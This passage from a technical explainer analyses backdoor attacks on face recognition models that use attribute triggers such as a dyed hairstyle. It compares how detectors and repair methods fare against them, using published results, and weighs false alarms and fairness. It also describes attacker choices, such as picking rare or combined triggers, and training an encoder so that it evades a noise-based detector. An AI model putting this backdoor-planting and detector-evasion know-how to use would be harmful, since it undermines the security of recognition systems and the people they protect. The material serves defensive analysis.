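The first row overstates the attacker's difficulty. If one person in 20 had the hairstyle, the training data would probably show it on people other than Tom, which would lower the ASR. The calculation also assumes that real hair works as well as edited hair, which nobody has shown. Accidents would recur for the same people, because many visitors come back. An employee with purple hair who is misidentified as Tom every morning will probably report it within a week.

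### Rare or inconspicuous

An attacker wants a trigger that nobody else has and nobody notices, but these aims conflict. Choosing a rare hairstyle, as Zhu and colleagues advise, also makes accidental activation less likely, but a guard will remember a purple hi-top haircut. Thick eyebrows attract no attention, but many people have them. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* excludes triggers such as "human eye" and "man" because they could easily appear in a picture by accident.

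A common attribute gives the attacker some deniability, while purple hair in 320 edited photographs is much harder to explain innocently. If Tom's photographs show him with a beard, an investigator has little reason to suspect anything, and many datasets that nobody has tampered with contain the same correlation.

Combining common attributes, such as a beard, round glasses and a shaved head, might reduce accidental activations, though this is untested. If each appears on one visitor in 20 and the three are independent, only one visitor in 8,000 has all of them. With 20,000 visits a day and an attack success rate of 80%, that means two accidental activations a day. But the network would have to learn to require all three attributes, so the training set would probably need to include pictures of other people with only one or two of them, labeled with those people's own names.

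*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that work only for someone with a secret key, and contrasts them with natural adversarial examples, which anyone could exploit. A hairstyle trigger requires no key, so someone who happens to have the hairstyle could activate it by chance, and anyone who learns about the backdoor can copy the hairstyle from a photograph. In this respect a planted hairstyle trigger is much like a natural weakness.

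### Hairstyles that follow culture or gender

Accidental activations wouldn't affect everyone equally. *FIDA* points out that eyebrow shape, lip colour, glasses and facial hair vary with age, gender expression and culture, so some people will resemble a trigger without meaning to. Hairstyles vary in the same way. Of the two cuts Zhu and colleagues used, the hi-top was popular among young Black Americans around 1990, and the jewfro is named for its association with Jewish people. Bright dye makes both styles rare, but if a network learned mostly the cut, accidental activations would largely affect people who wear it undyed.

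*FIDA* does compare the ASR across racial groups. With "White" as the target class, it ranged from 99.08% to 99.74% for the other four groups in the dataset, so the backdoor worked about equally well on all of them. But everyone in this test was given the trigger. If one person in 100 in one group naturally has the trigger and one in 10,000 in another, the first group will accidentally activate the backdoor 100 times as often per person, even with identical ASRs. *FIDA* acknowledges that it didn't measure how often the triggers occur naturally.

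The harm from an accidental misidentification also depends on the system. If a face recognition door lock misidentifies someone as Tom, they may get in without noticing, or may find that the system fails to recognise them under their own name. *FIDA* mentions denial of service and inaccurate assessments among the possible harms.

Defences can be unfair too. Filtering out pictures with unusual hair would make the recogniser worse at identifying people whose hairstyles are rare in the dataset. *FIDA* recommends looking for abnormal behaviour in the model and not treating glasses, makeup or facial hair as suspicious in themselves. This approach would flag natural correlations as well as planted ones, but correcting either kind would benefit people with the hairstyle. If Tom is the only person with locs in a dataset, for example, adding correctly labelled photographs of many other people with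 locs should weaken the link to him, even if nobody finds out how the link arose.

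## Finding an attribute trigger in a suspect model

A company that has bought a face recogniser, or trained one on photographs from the internet, may want to know whether some hairstyle makes it identify people as Tom. The company can search for such a link in the training images, the finished model, or the pictures the model receives in use, but no general test can tell whether the link was planted or accidental.

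The choice depends partly on how the company got the model. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who has one copy of someone else's model, a few clean pictures and no access to the model's parameters. Among more than 20 earlier techniques, they identify only two that work under these conditions, and both look for patches. A victim of BAAT has the parameters and all the training images, but doesn't know which images are clean.

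### What the common detectors look for

Activation clustering sorts the training images under each name into two groups, based on how strongly they activate neurons near the end of the network. After a BadNets attack, some pictures labelled "Tom" show Tom and the rest show other people with a white square. The method assumes that the network labels the first set "Tom" because of his face and the second because of the square, so the two sets should activate different neurons. A related method, Spectral Signatures, looks for statistical outliers instead of groups.

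In BAAT's dataset, every picture labelled "Tom" shows his face, so many of the same neurons should respond to all of them. Even if the purple-haired pictures formed a separate group, the defender would have to decide which group to discard. A common rule, discarding the smaller group, would remove Tom's 80 genuine pictures and keep the 320 edited ones.

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang and colleagues, examines the model instead. It uses trigger inversion, a search for an input change that sends most images to one class. For each name y, it looks for the mask M and pattern t that minimise

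L(F_θ((1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ t), y) + λ|M|

over a set of clean pictures x, where |M| is the size of the mask and λ sets how heavily size counts. It normally takes a large change to make a network identify everyone as Tom. If a white square is enough, the search should find a small mask for "Tom" and much larger ones for the other names, and this difference raises the alarm.

Hair is a much larger trigger than the white square that Zhu and colleagues used for comparison when they tested *Neural Cleanse*. The square was 12 × 12 = 144 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, while hair that fills a fifth of the picture covers about 3,300 pixels. A single mask and pattern also can't represent a haircut that an editor fits to each head separately.

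STRIP examines incoming pictures. It blends each one with several random clean pictures and checks whether the predicted name changes. A bright square usually remains visible in the blend, so the network keeps answering "Tom". STRIP measures this with the entropy

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

where p_k is the probability that the network gives to name k. Entropy is zero when the network is certain of one name and rises as the probability spreads over more names, so low entropy raises the alarm. But a purple hi-top blended with someone else's long brown hair may no longer look purple or like a hi-top. Another method, SCALE-UP, multiplies the pixel values and looks for predictions that stay the same. It could also miss a hairstyle trigger, since brightening a picture changes the colour of the hair.

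### Detection rates for worn objects

Nobody seems to have tested these detectors on photographs of real hair. The nearest evidence comes from Wenger and colleagues, who ran four of them on models with backdoors triggered by worn objects. One of the four was *Neural Cleanse*, which three members of the team had also worked on. The table gives the share of backdoored models that *Neural Cleanse* flagged and the share of poisoned pictures that each of the other three caught.

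| Object | *Neural Cleanse* | Spectral Signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| White sticker | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

*Neural Cleanse* did best on the dots and the sticker, the objects most like a pixel patch. It missed the bandana in all ten models, which fits its assumption that triggers are small. But it also missed the tattoos, which are small, perhaps because a real tattoo shifts and tilts with the face while the method searches for one fixed pattern.

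Activation clustering flagged 58% to 74% of the clean pictures, a higher share than its average for the poisoned ones. Wenger and colleagues attribute this to triggered and clean pictures activating many of the same neurons, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.86, possibly because the network had already learned features that resemble real objects.

The number of poisoned pictures may be another reason. With about 428 clean training pictures and a poisoning rate of 25%, the attacker would add about 143 pictures under the target's name, where there are only about 43 genuine ones. A rule that discards the smaller group would then tend to discard the genuine pictures, as it would with BAAT.

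Catching 44% of the poisoned pictures also helps little if the rest are enough for the attack to work. Removing that share would lower the poisoning rate from 25% to about 16%. When Wenger and colleagues deleted the pictures that Spectral Signatures had flagged and retrained the model, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by less than two percentage points.

When set to reject 5% of clean pictures, STRIP rejected 41% of pictures with the sunglasses trigger. Blending therefore provides some information, but an attacker who can try three times will probably get through.

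### What BAAT's tests of detection show

Zhu and colleagues compared BAAT with a BadNets attack using the same two detectors, which screen incoming pictures. For SCALE-UP, they report the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| | BadNets, faces | BAAT, faces | BadNets, ImageNet | BAAT, ImageNet |
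|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, entropy | 0.220 | 0.814 | 0.446 | 1.039 |
| SCALE-UP, AUROC | 0.853 | 0.472 | 0.936 | 0.310 |

On faces, the SCALE-UP detector did slightly worse than guessing. On ImageNet, where the trigger was an oil-painting style, it rated triggered pictures less suspicious than clean ones in 69% of comparisons. A defender could do better than chance by reversing the test, but would have to know what sort of trigger to expect.

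The STRIP figures show that BAAT is harder to detect than a white square. But Zhu and colleagues give no entropy for clean pictures, so the figures don't show whether STRIP would miss it. If clean faces had an average entropy of 0.8, the purple-haired ones would be hard to distinguish from them, but if the average were 2, STRIP might still detect many of the purple-haired faces.

Their evidence on *Neural Cleanse* has a similar gap. For the BadNets model, the search recovered something close to the white square. For BAAT, it recovered a pattern that Zhu and colleagues call "meaningless" and that wasn't concentrated on the hair, so it didn't find the hairstyle. But *Neural Cleanse* flags a name based on a score for how unusually small its mask is, whatever the mask looks like, and they don't report that score. It might still have flagged Tom without identifying the hairstyle as the trigger.

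### Repairing a model without finding the trigger

A defender can also try to remove any backdoor without knowing what the trigger is. Zhu and colleagues tested four repair methods on ResNet-18.

Fine-tuning the last layer for 30 epochs on half of the clean training images left the ASR on faces above 70%. This is expected if earlier layers have learned to detect purple hair, because training on clean images without purple hair does little to change how the last layer uses that feature. Pruning, which switches off parts of the last convolutional layer, lowered the ASR, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

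The other two methods gave these results:

| Repair | Accuracy, faces | ASR, faces | Accuracy, ImageNet | ASR, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.15% | 80.60% | 82.46% | 59.28% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 77.65% | 17.60% | 82.06% | 43.08% |
| Neural attention distillation | 74.40% | 76.25% | 68.16% | 14.38% |

Mode connectivity repair removed most of the hairstyle backdoor, and accuracy rose by half a point. It starts with two sets of network parameters, w₁ and w₂, and trains a curved path between them. In its usual quadratic form, the path is

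w(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)v + t²w₂

where t runs from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only v, the bend in the path, so that networks along the path do well on clean pictures. Zhu and colleagues used the attacked network and a fine-tuned copy of it as the two ends, and took the network at t = 0.2. If w₁ is the attacked network, the result is 64% w₁, 32% v and 4% w₂. The hope is that the path preserves what the network needs for clean pictures but not the response to the trigger, which the clean pictures never exercise.

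Zhu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that BAAT resists both methods "to a large extent", noting that its ASR remained above 15% in many cases. That threshold is low, since they count anything below 20% as a failure in their own comparison of attacks. The 17.60% probably includes Tom's own test photographs, and without them it would be nearer 13%. On faces, the claim of resistance holds for neural attention distillation but not for mode connectivity repair.

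A defender shouldn't rely on this one success, however. Zhu and colleagues report it for one network and one hairstyle, and the repair used 10% of the training images, about 40 per person, all known to be clean. Someone who picked 10% at random from the poisoned dataset would get mostly purple-haired pictures of Tom. The method that worked on faces did badly on ImageNet, while distillation worked on ImageNet but did badly on faces. Without knowing the trigger, the defender can't measure the ASR, so can't tell which repair has worked.

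The same measurement problem affects the results for MIMIC, which trains a new encoder to imitate a suspect one on clean pictures. *FIDA* reports that after MIMIC, its eyebrow trigger still had an ASR of about 45% on race classification and about 3% on emotion recognition. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than with a clean encoder. An encoder trained without the term that creates the backdoor also had an ASR of 45.30% on the race task, so MIMIC may have removed nearly all of the backdoor, although *FIDA* treats the 45% as a sign that it survived.

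### Searching the network's internal features

Some methods look for the trigger in the network's internal representation, where curls in different places can still count as the same feature. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) introduced one such method, FeatureRE, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. It splits the network into a part A, which turns a picture into internal features, and a part B, which turns those features into a prediction. The default split is at the last convolutional layer.

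Their main observation is that triggered pictures have something in common at this point even when their pixels don't. In networks backdoored with six different attacks, a small set of neurons took similar values for most triggered pictures, whatever else the pictures showed. In geometric terms, the pictures lie close to a hyperplane, a flat slice through the space of possible features. FeatureRE searches for that slice:

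1. A generative network F changes clean pictures x into candidate triggered pictures F(x).
2. A mask m selects some of the internal features, and t is their average over the candidate pictures.
3. The method puts t into the selected features of clean pictures and checks whether B now predicts the target class y.
4. It adjusts F and m to make this happen more often.

Written out, it minimises

L(B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x) + m ⊙ t), y)

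under three limits. F(x) must stay close to x, the selected features must vary little between candidate pictures, and m must be small. The formula looks like that of *Neural Cleanse*, but the mask now covers features instead of pixels. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the recovered trigger has an ASR above 80%.

FeatureRE's average detection accuracy was 93% on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacks included WaNet, ISSBA and colour filters, which change the whole picture. FeatureRE repairs a model by reversing the sign of the selected neurons' outputs. With ten clean pictures per class, this cut the attack success rate to 0.26% and left accuracy almost unchanged.

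None of the four datasets is a face dataset, and a haircut conflicts with the first limit, on the distance between F(x) and x. FeatureRE measures this distance as the mean squared difference of their pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.04 gives a distance of 0.04² = 0.0016. Changing only the hair by 0.4, where it fills a quarter of the picture, gives 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.04, or 25 times as much.

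The defender could relax the limit, but then F might learn to redraw everyone's face as Tom's. That would also work on a clean model, which should label a picture that looks like Tom as "Tom". A better limit might keep the face fixed and let only the hair change, although the defender would then be guessing where the trigger is. The 80% threshold could also cause trouble, because BAAT's ASR was 78% to 81%, so the search would have to find a change at least as effective as the real hairstyle.

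*Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examines individual neurons. Its method, SODA, targets semantic backdoors like the green cars, where the attacker changes only the labels. The paper's running example is a digit classifier that classifies an 8 on a blue background as a 3. The classifier is 98.2% accurate on ordinary pictures, and the attack succeeds 98.3% of the time.

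SODA changes the output of one hidden neuron from x to ax + b and measures the effect on the score for each class c:

effect = |E[y_c] − E[y_c | do(x = ax + b)]|

E is an average over clean pictures, and "do" means that the defender sets the value directly instead of waiting for a picture to produce it. If the average score for "Tom" rises from 1 to 6 when the defender turns up one neuron, the effect is 5 and that neuron is a suspect. The constant b matters because the clean pictures may contain no purple hair, so the neuron's output may be zero. Adding b switches the neuron on even then, whereas multiplication alone would leave the output at zero.

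SODA then infers a victim class and a target class from the pattern of influential neurons. It uses these classes to reconstruct some triggered examples, then adjusts the neurons so that the model labels the examples correctly. Sun and colleagues tested SODA on 21 networks and six datasets, with two semantic backdoors per dataset, and report that it detected and removed the backdoors while preserving accuracy. Existing methods, including *Neural Cleanse*, were ineffective or unreliable.

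SODA looks for triggers that are closer to a hairstyle than anything *Neural Cleanse* looks for, but it assumes that the attacker wants to turn one particular class into another, such as cars into frogs. BAAT is meant to make the model identify anyone with purple hair as Tom. Its training pictures also have correct labels, so the model learns to associate both purple hair and Tom's face with Tom. Increasing the activation of a neuron that responds to Tom's nose should therefore raise his score too, although that neuron is a normal part of recognizing him. SODA would have to distinguish it from a neuron that responds to purple hair. Even then, its output is a pair of class names, which wouldn't identify purple hair as the trigger.

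### Putting a name to the trigger

An investigator who wants to photograph volunteers in wigs must first know which hairstyle to test. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, tried to recover the trigger as a recognisable object. They probably wrote the paper some years before posting it, since it describes Wenger and colleagues' 2020 preprint as recent.

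The method first finds a rough pattern of pixels that makes the model identify most faces as one person, the target. This is much like *Neural Cleanse*, but it favours patterns with few edges. For each of 50 accessories (sunglasses, hats, masks, fake moustaches and bow ties in various colours), it then finds where on the face the accessory best matches the pattern. Finally, it pastes each accessory there on clean photographs and ranks the accessories by how often they change the prediction to the target.

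Raj and colleagues trained 50 backdoored networks, each with a different accessory as the trigger. The list they searched contained accessories similar to the triggers, but not the triggers themselves. A search counts as successful here if its top five results included an object of the right type and colour.

| Search | List of 50 | List of 151 | Two objects as the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues' method | 74% | 68% | 20% |
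| Brute force | 56% | 38% | 0% |

Brute force means pasting every object at several positions and sizes, so the rough pattern helped most when the list of objects was long. The last column covers only ten networks, so 20% is two networks.

This method couldn't identify a purple hi-top as the trigger, because its list includes no hair. It might return a purple hat, which would be a useful clue. In 92% of the networks, the best object it found worked on over 80% of faces, even though the trigger's actual type and colour reached the top five in only 74%. An object similar to the trigger can evidently set off a backdoor, as Wenger and colleagues found with other bandanas. Raj and colleagues mention wigs as a common disguise, and a defender could add pictures of them to the list.

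*DeBackdoor* also searches within limits set in advance. It uses simulated annealing, which makes small random changes to a trigger, keeps those that raise the ASR, and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The defender has to supply general templates, such as patches, filters and warps. A hairstyle isn't one of them, but the search doesn't need gradients, so it could in principle work with an attribute editor. Each step would change a word in the description (for example, "purple hi-top" to "purple bob"), edit some clean photographs to match, and count how many the model identifies as "Tom". Nobody seems to have tried this. The edited photographs would also contain any traces that the editor leaves.

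*From Detection to Correction* (2025) uses models that can interpret pictures and describe them in words. Five of them, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, receive each photograph with a request to look for suspicious visual artefacts, and a picture counts as poisoned if at least three agree. The test used 100 pictures from each of three datasets:

| Dataset | Poisoned pictures caught | Clean pictures flagged |
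|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 10 of 10 | 5 of 90 |
| LFW | 17 of 17 | 1 of 83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 90 |

A detection score of ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69%. The vote also hides large differences between the models. On PubFig, one flagged 48% of the clean pictures and another flagged none. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well perform better.

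This detector's answers are free text, so they could include a hairstyle that no one had listed in advance. But the detector is prompted to find anything that looks unnatural or digitally added, and the examples given are stickers, makeup, hats and glasses, not hair. BAAT's hairstyle is meant to be rare but not abnormal, so the detector should miss a good edit, and a real haircut contains no digital changes. The paper leaves semantic backdoors to future work.

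For hair, the defender might do better to show one of these models all 400 photographs of Tom alongside everyone else's and ask what, other than his face, distinguishes Tom's photographs. Purple hair would be an obvious answer.

The detector's second stage changes the pixels of a flagged picture until a clean classifier gives the right answer. It succeeded on every poisoned picture, but only because it already had each person's true name and a classifier trained on clean data. A face recognition system at a locked door doesn't know who the person is, and a company with a clean classifier could use it instead of the suspect model.

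### What false alarms cost

*FIDA* shows that a high detection rate can be misleading. DeDe, one of the defences it tests, trains a decoder to reconstruct clean pictures. It then hides parts of each incoming picture and flags the picture if the decoder reconstructs it poorly. DeDe flagged 4,557 of 4,558 pictures with the eyebrow trigger (99.98%), but also 4,538 of 4,741 clean ones (95.72%).

The decoder had learned from one collection of faces and the test pictures came from another, so it may have treated almost every new picture as strange. Its scores weren't worthless, since a triggered picture scored higher than a clean one in 82% of comparisons. But a stricter threshold lets most of the triggered pictures through:

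| Clean pictures rejected | Triggered pictures caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.68% |
| 5% | 30.63% |
| 10% | 45.68% |
| 95.72% | 99.98% |

At the rates in the last row, a building with 20,000 visits a day would turn away about 19,000 honest visitors daily, and even at the rates in the first row it would stop 200. If one attacker came each day, guards working at the first-row rates would catch one about every ten days, after roughly 2,000 false alarms.

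Detectors that examine the model can have the same problem. BARBIE compares measurements of a suspect encoder with the range found in clean ones. It flagged every encoder that *FIDA* had backdoored, but also 53% to 57% of the clean profiles, apparently because the clean encoders had been trained on different kinds of data and varied too much.

Other detectors tested in *FIDA* missed the backdoor. ASSET, which is meant to separate poisoned training images from clean ones, flagged 0.08% of the triggered pictures and 0.20% of the clean ones. DECREE searches for a small trigger, as *Neural Cleanse* does, but in an encoder. It reports a backdoor when its measured value is below 0.10, and the value here was 0.11, so it missed narrowly.

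*FIDA*'s attacker also trained the encoder to evade one family of detectors. SymND, which was designed for face encoders, adds noise to a picture and flags it if the embedding hardly changes. Against a version of the attack without this evasion training, SymND cut the ASR from 99.65% to 1.20%. When the attacker added a term to the training objective that makes the embeddings of triggered pictures unstable under noise, the ASR after SymND was 99.82%.

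A BAAT attacker can't add such a term, because the victim runs the training. SymND's success against the simpler attack is so some reason to think it might work on hairstyle triggers, though nobody has tried it on one. *FIDA* suggests combining several signs, such as a jump in a person's embedding between video frames when their face has barely moved.

### What an alarm proves

Suppose a search returns "purple hair", and the model identifies 80% of clean photographs as "Tom" once they are edited to show purple hair. This proves that the model has a weakness to edited purple hair. Popovic and colleagues count any trigger with a high attack success rate as a vulnerability, whether it is deliberate or accidental.

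A detector's alarm isn't enough to accuse anyone. Raj and colleagues report that their detector caught 94% of poisoned networks, but it also flagged five of the ten clean networks they tested. They suggest that these five contained accidental backdoors. If so, the detector was right to flag them, but an investigator who treated each alarm as an attack would have been wrong five times. Evidence of intent has to come from the history of the training files.

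The alarm also doesn't show that the weakness works at a real door. FeatureRE changes features inside the network, Raj and colleagues paste in pictures of objects, and an attribute editor redraws the face along with the hair. Wearing a purple wig does none of these, so testing the weakness at a door still requires photographing people in wigs and processing the photographs with the installed system's own crop and matcher.

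The company learns less if the search finds nothing, because the model may still have a backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* found nothing in any of the ten bandana models, even though they identified people wearing a bandana as the target 98% of the time.
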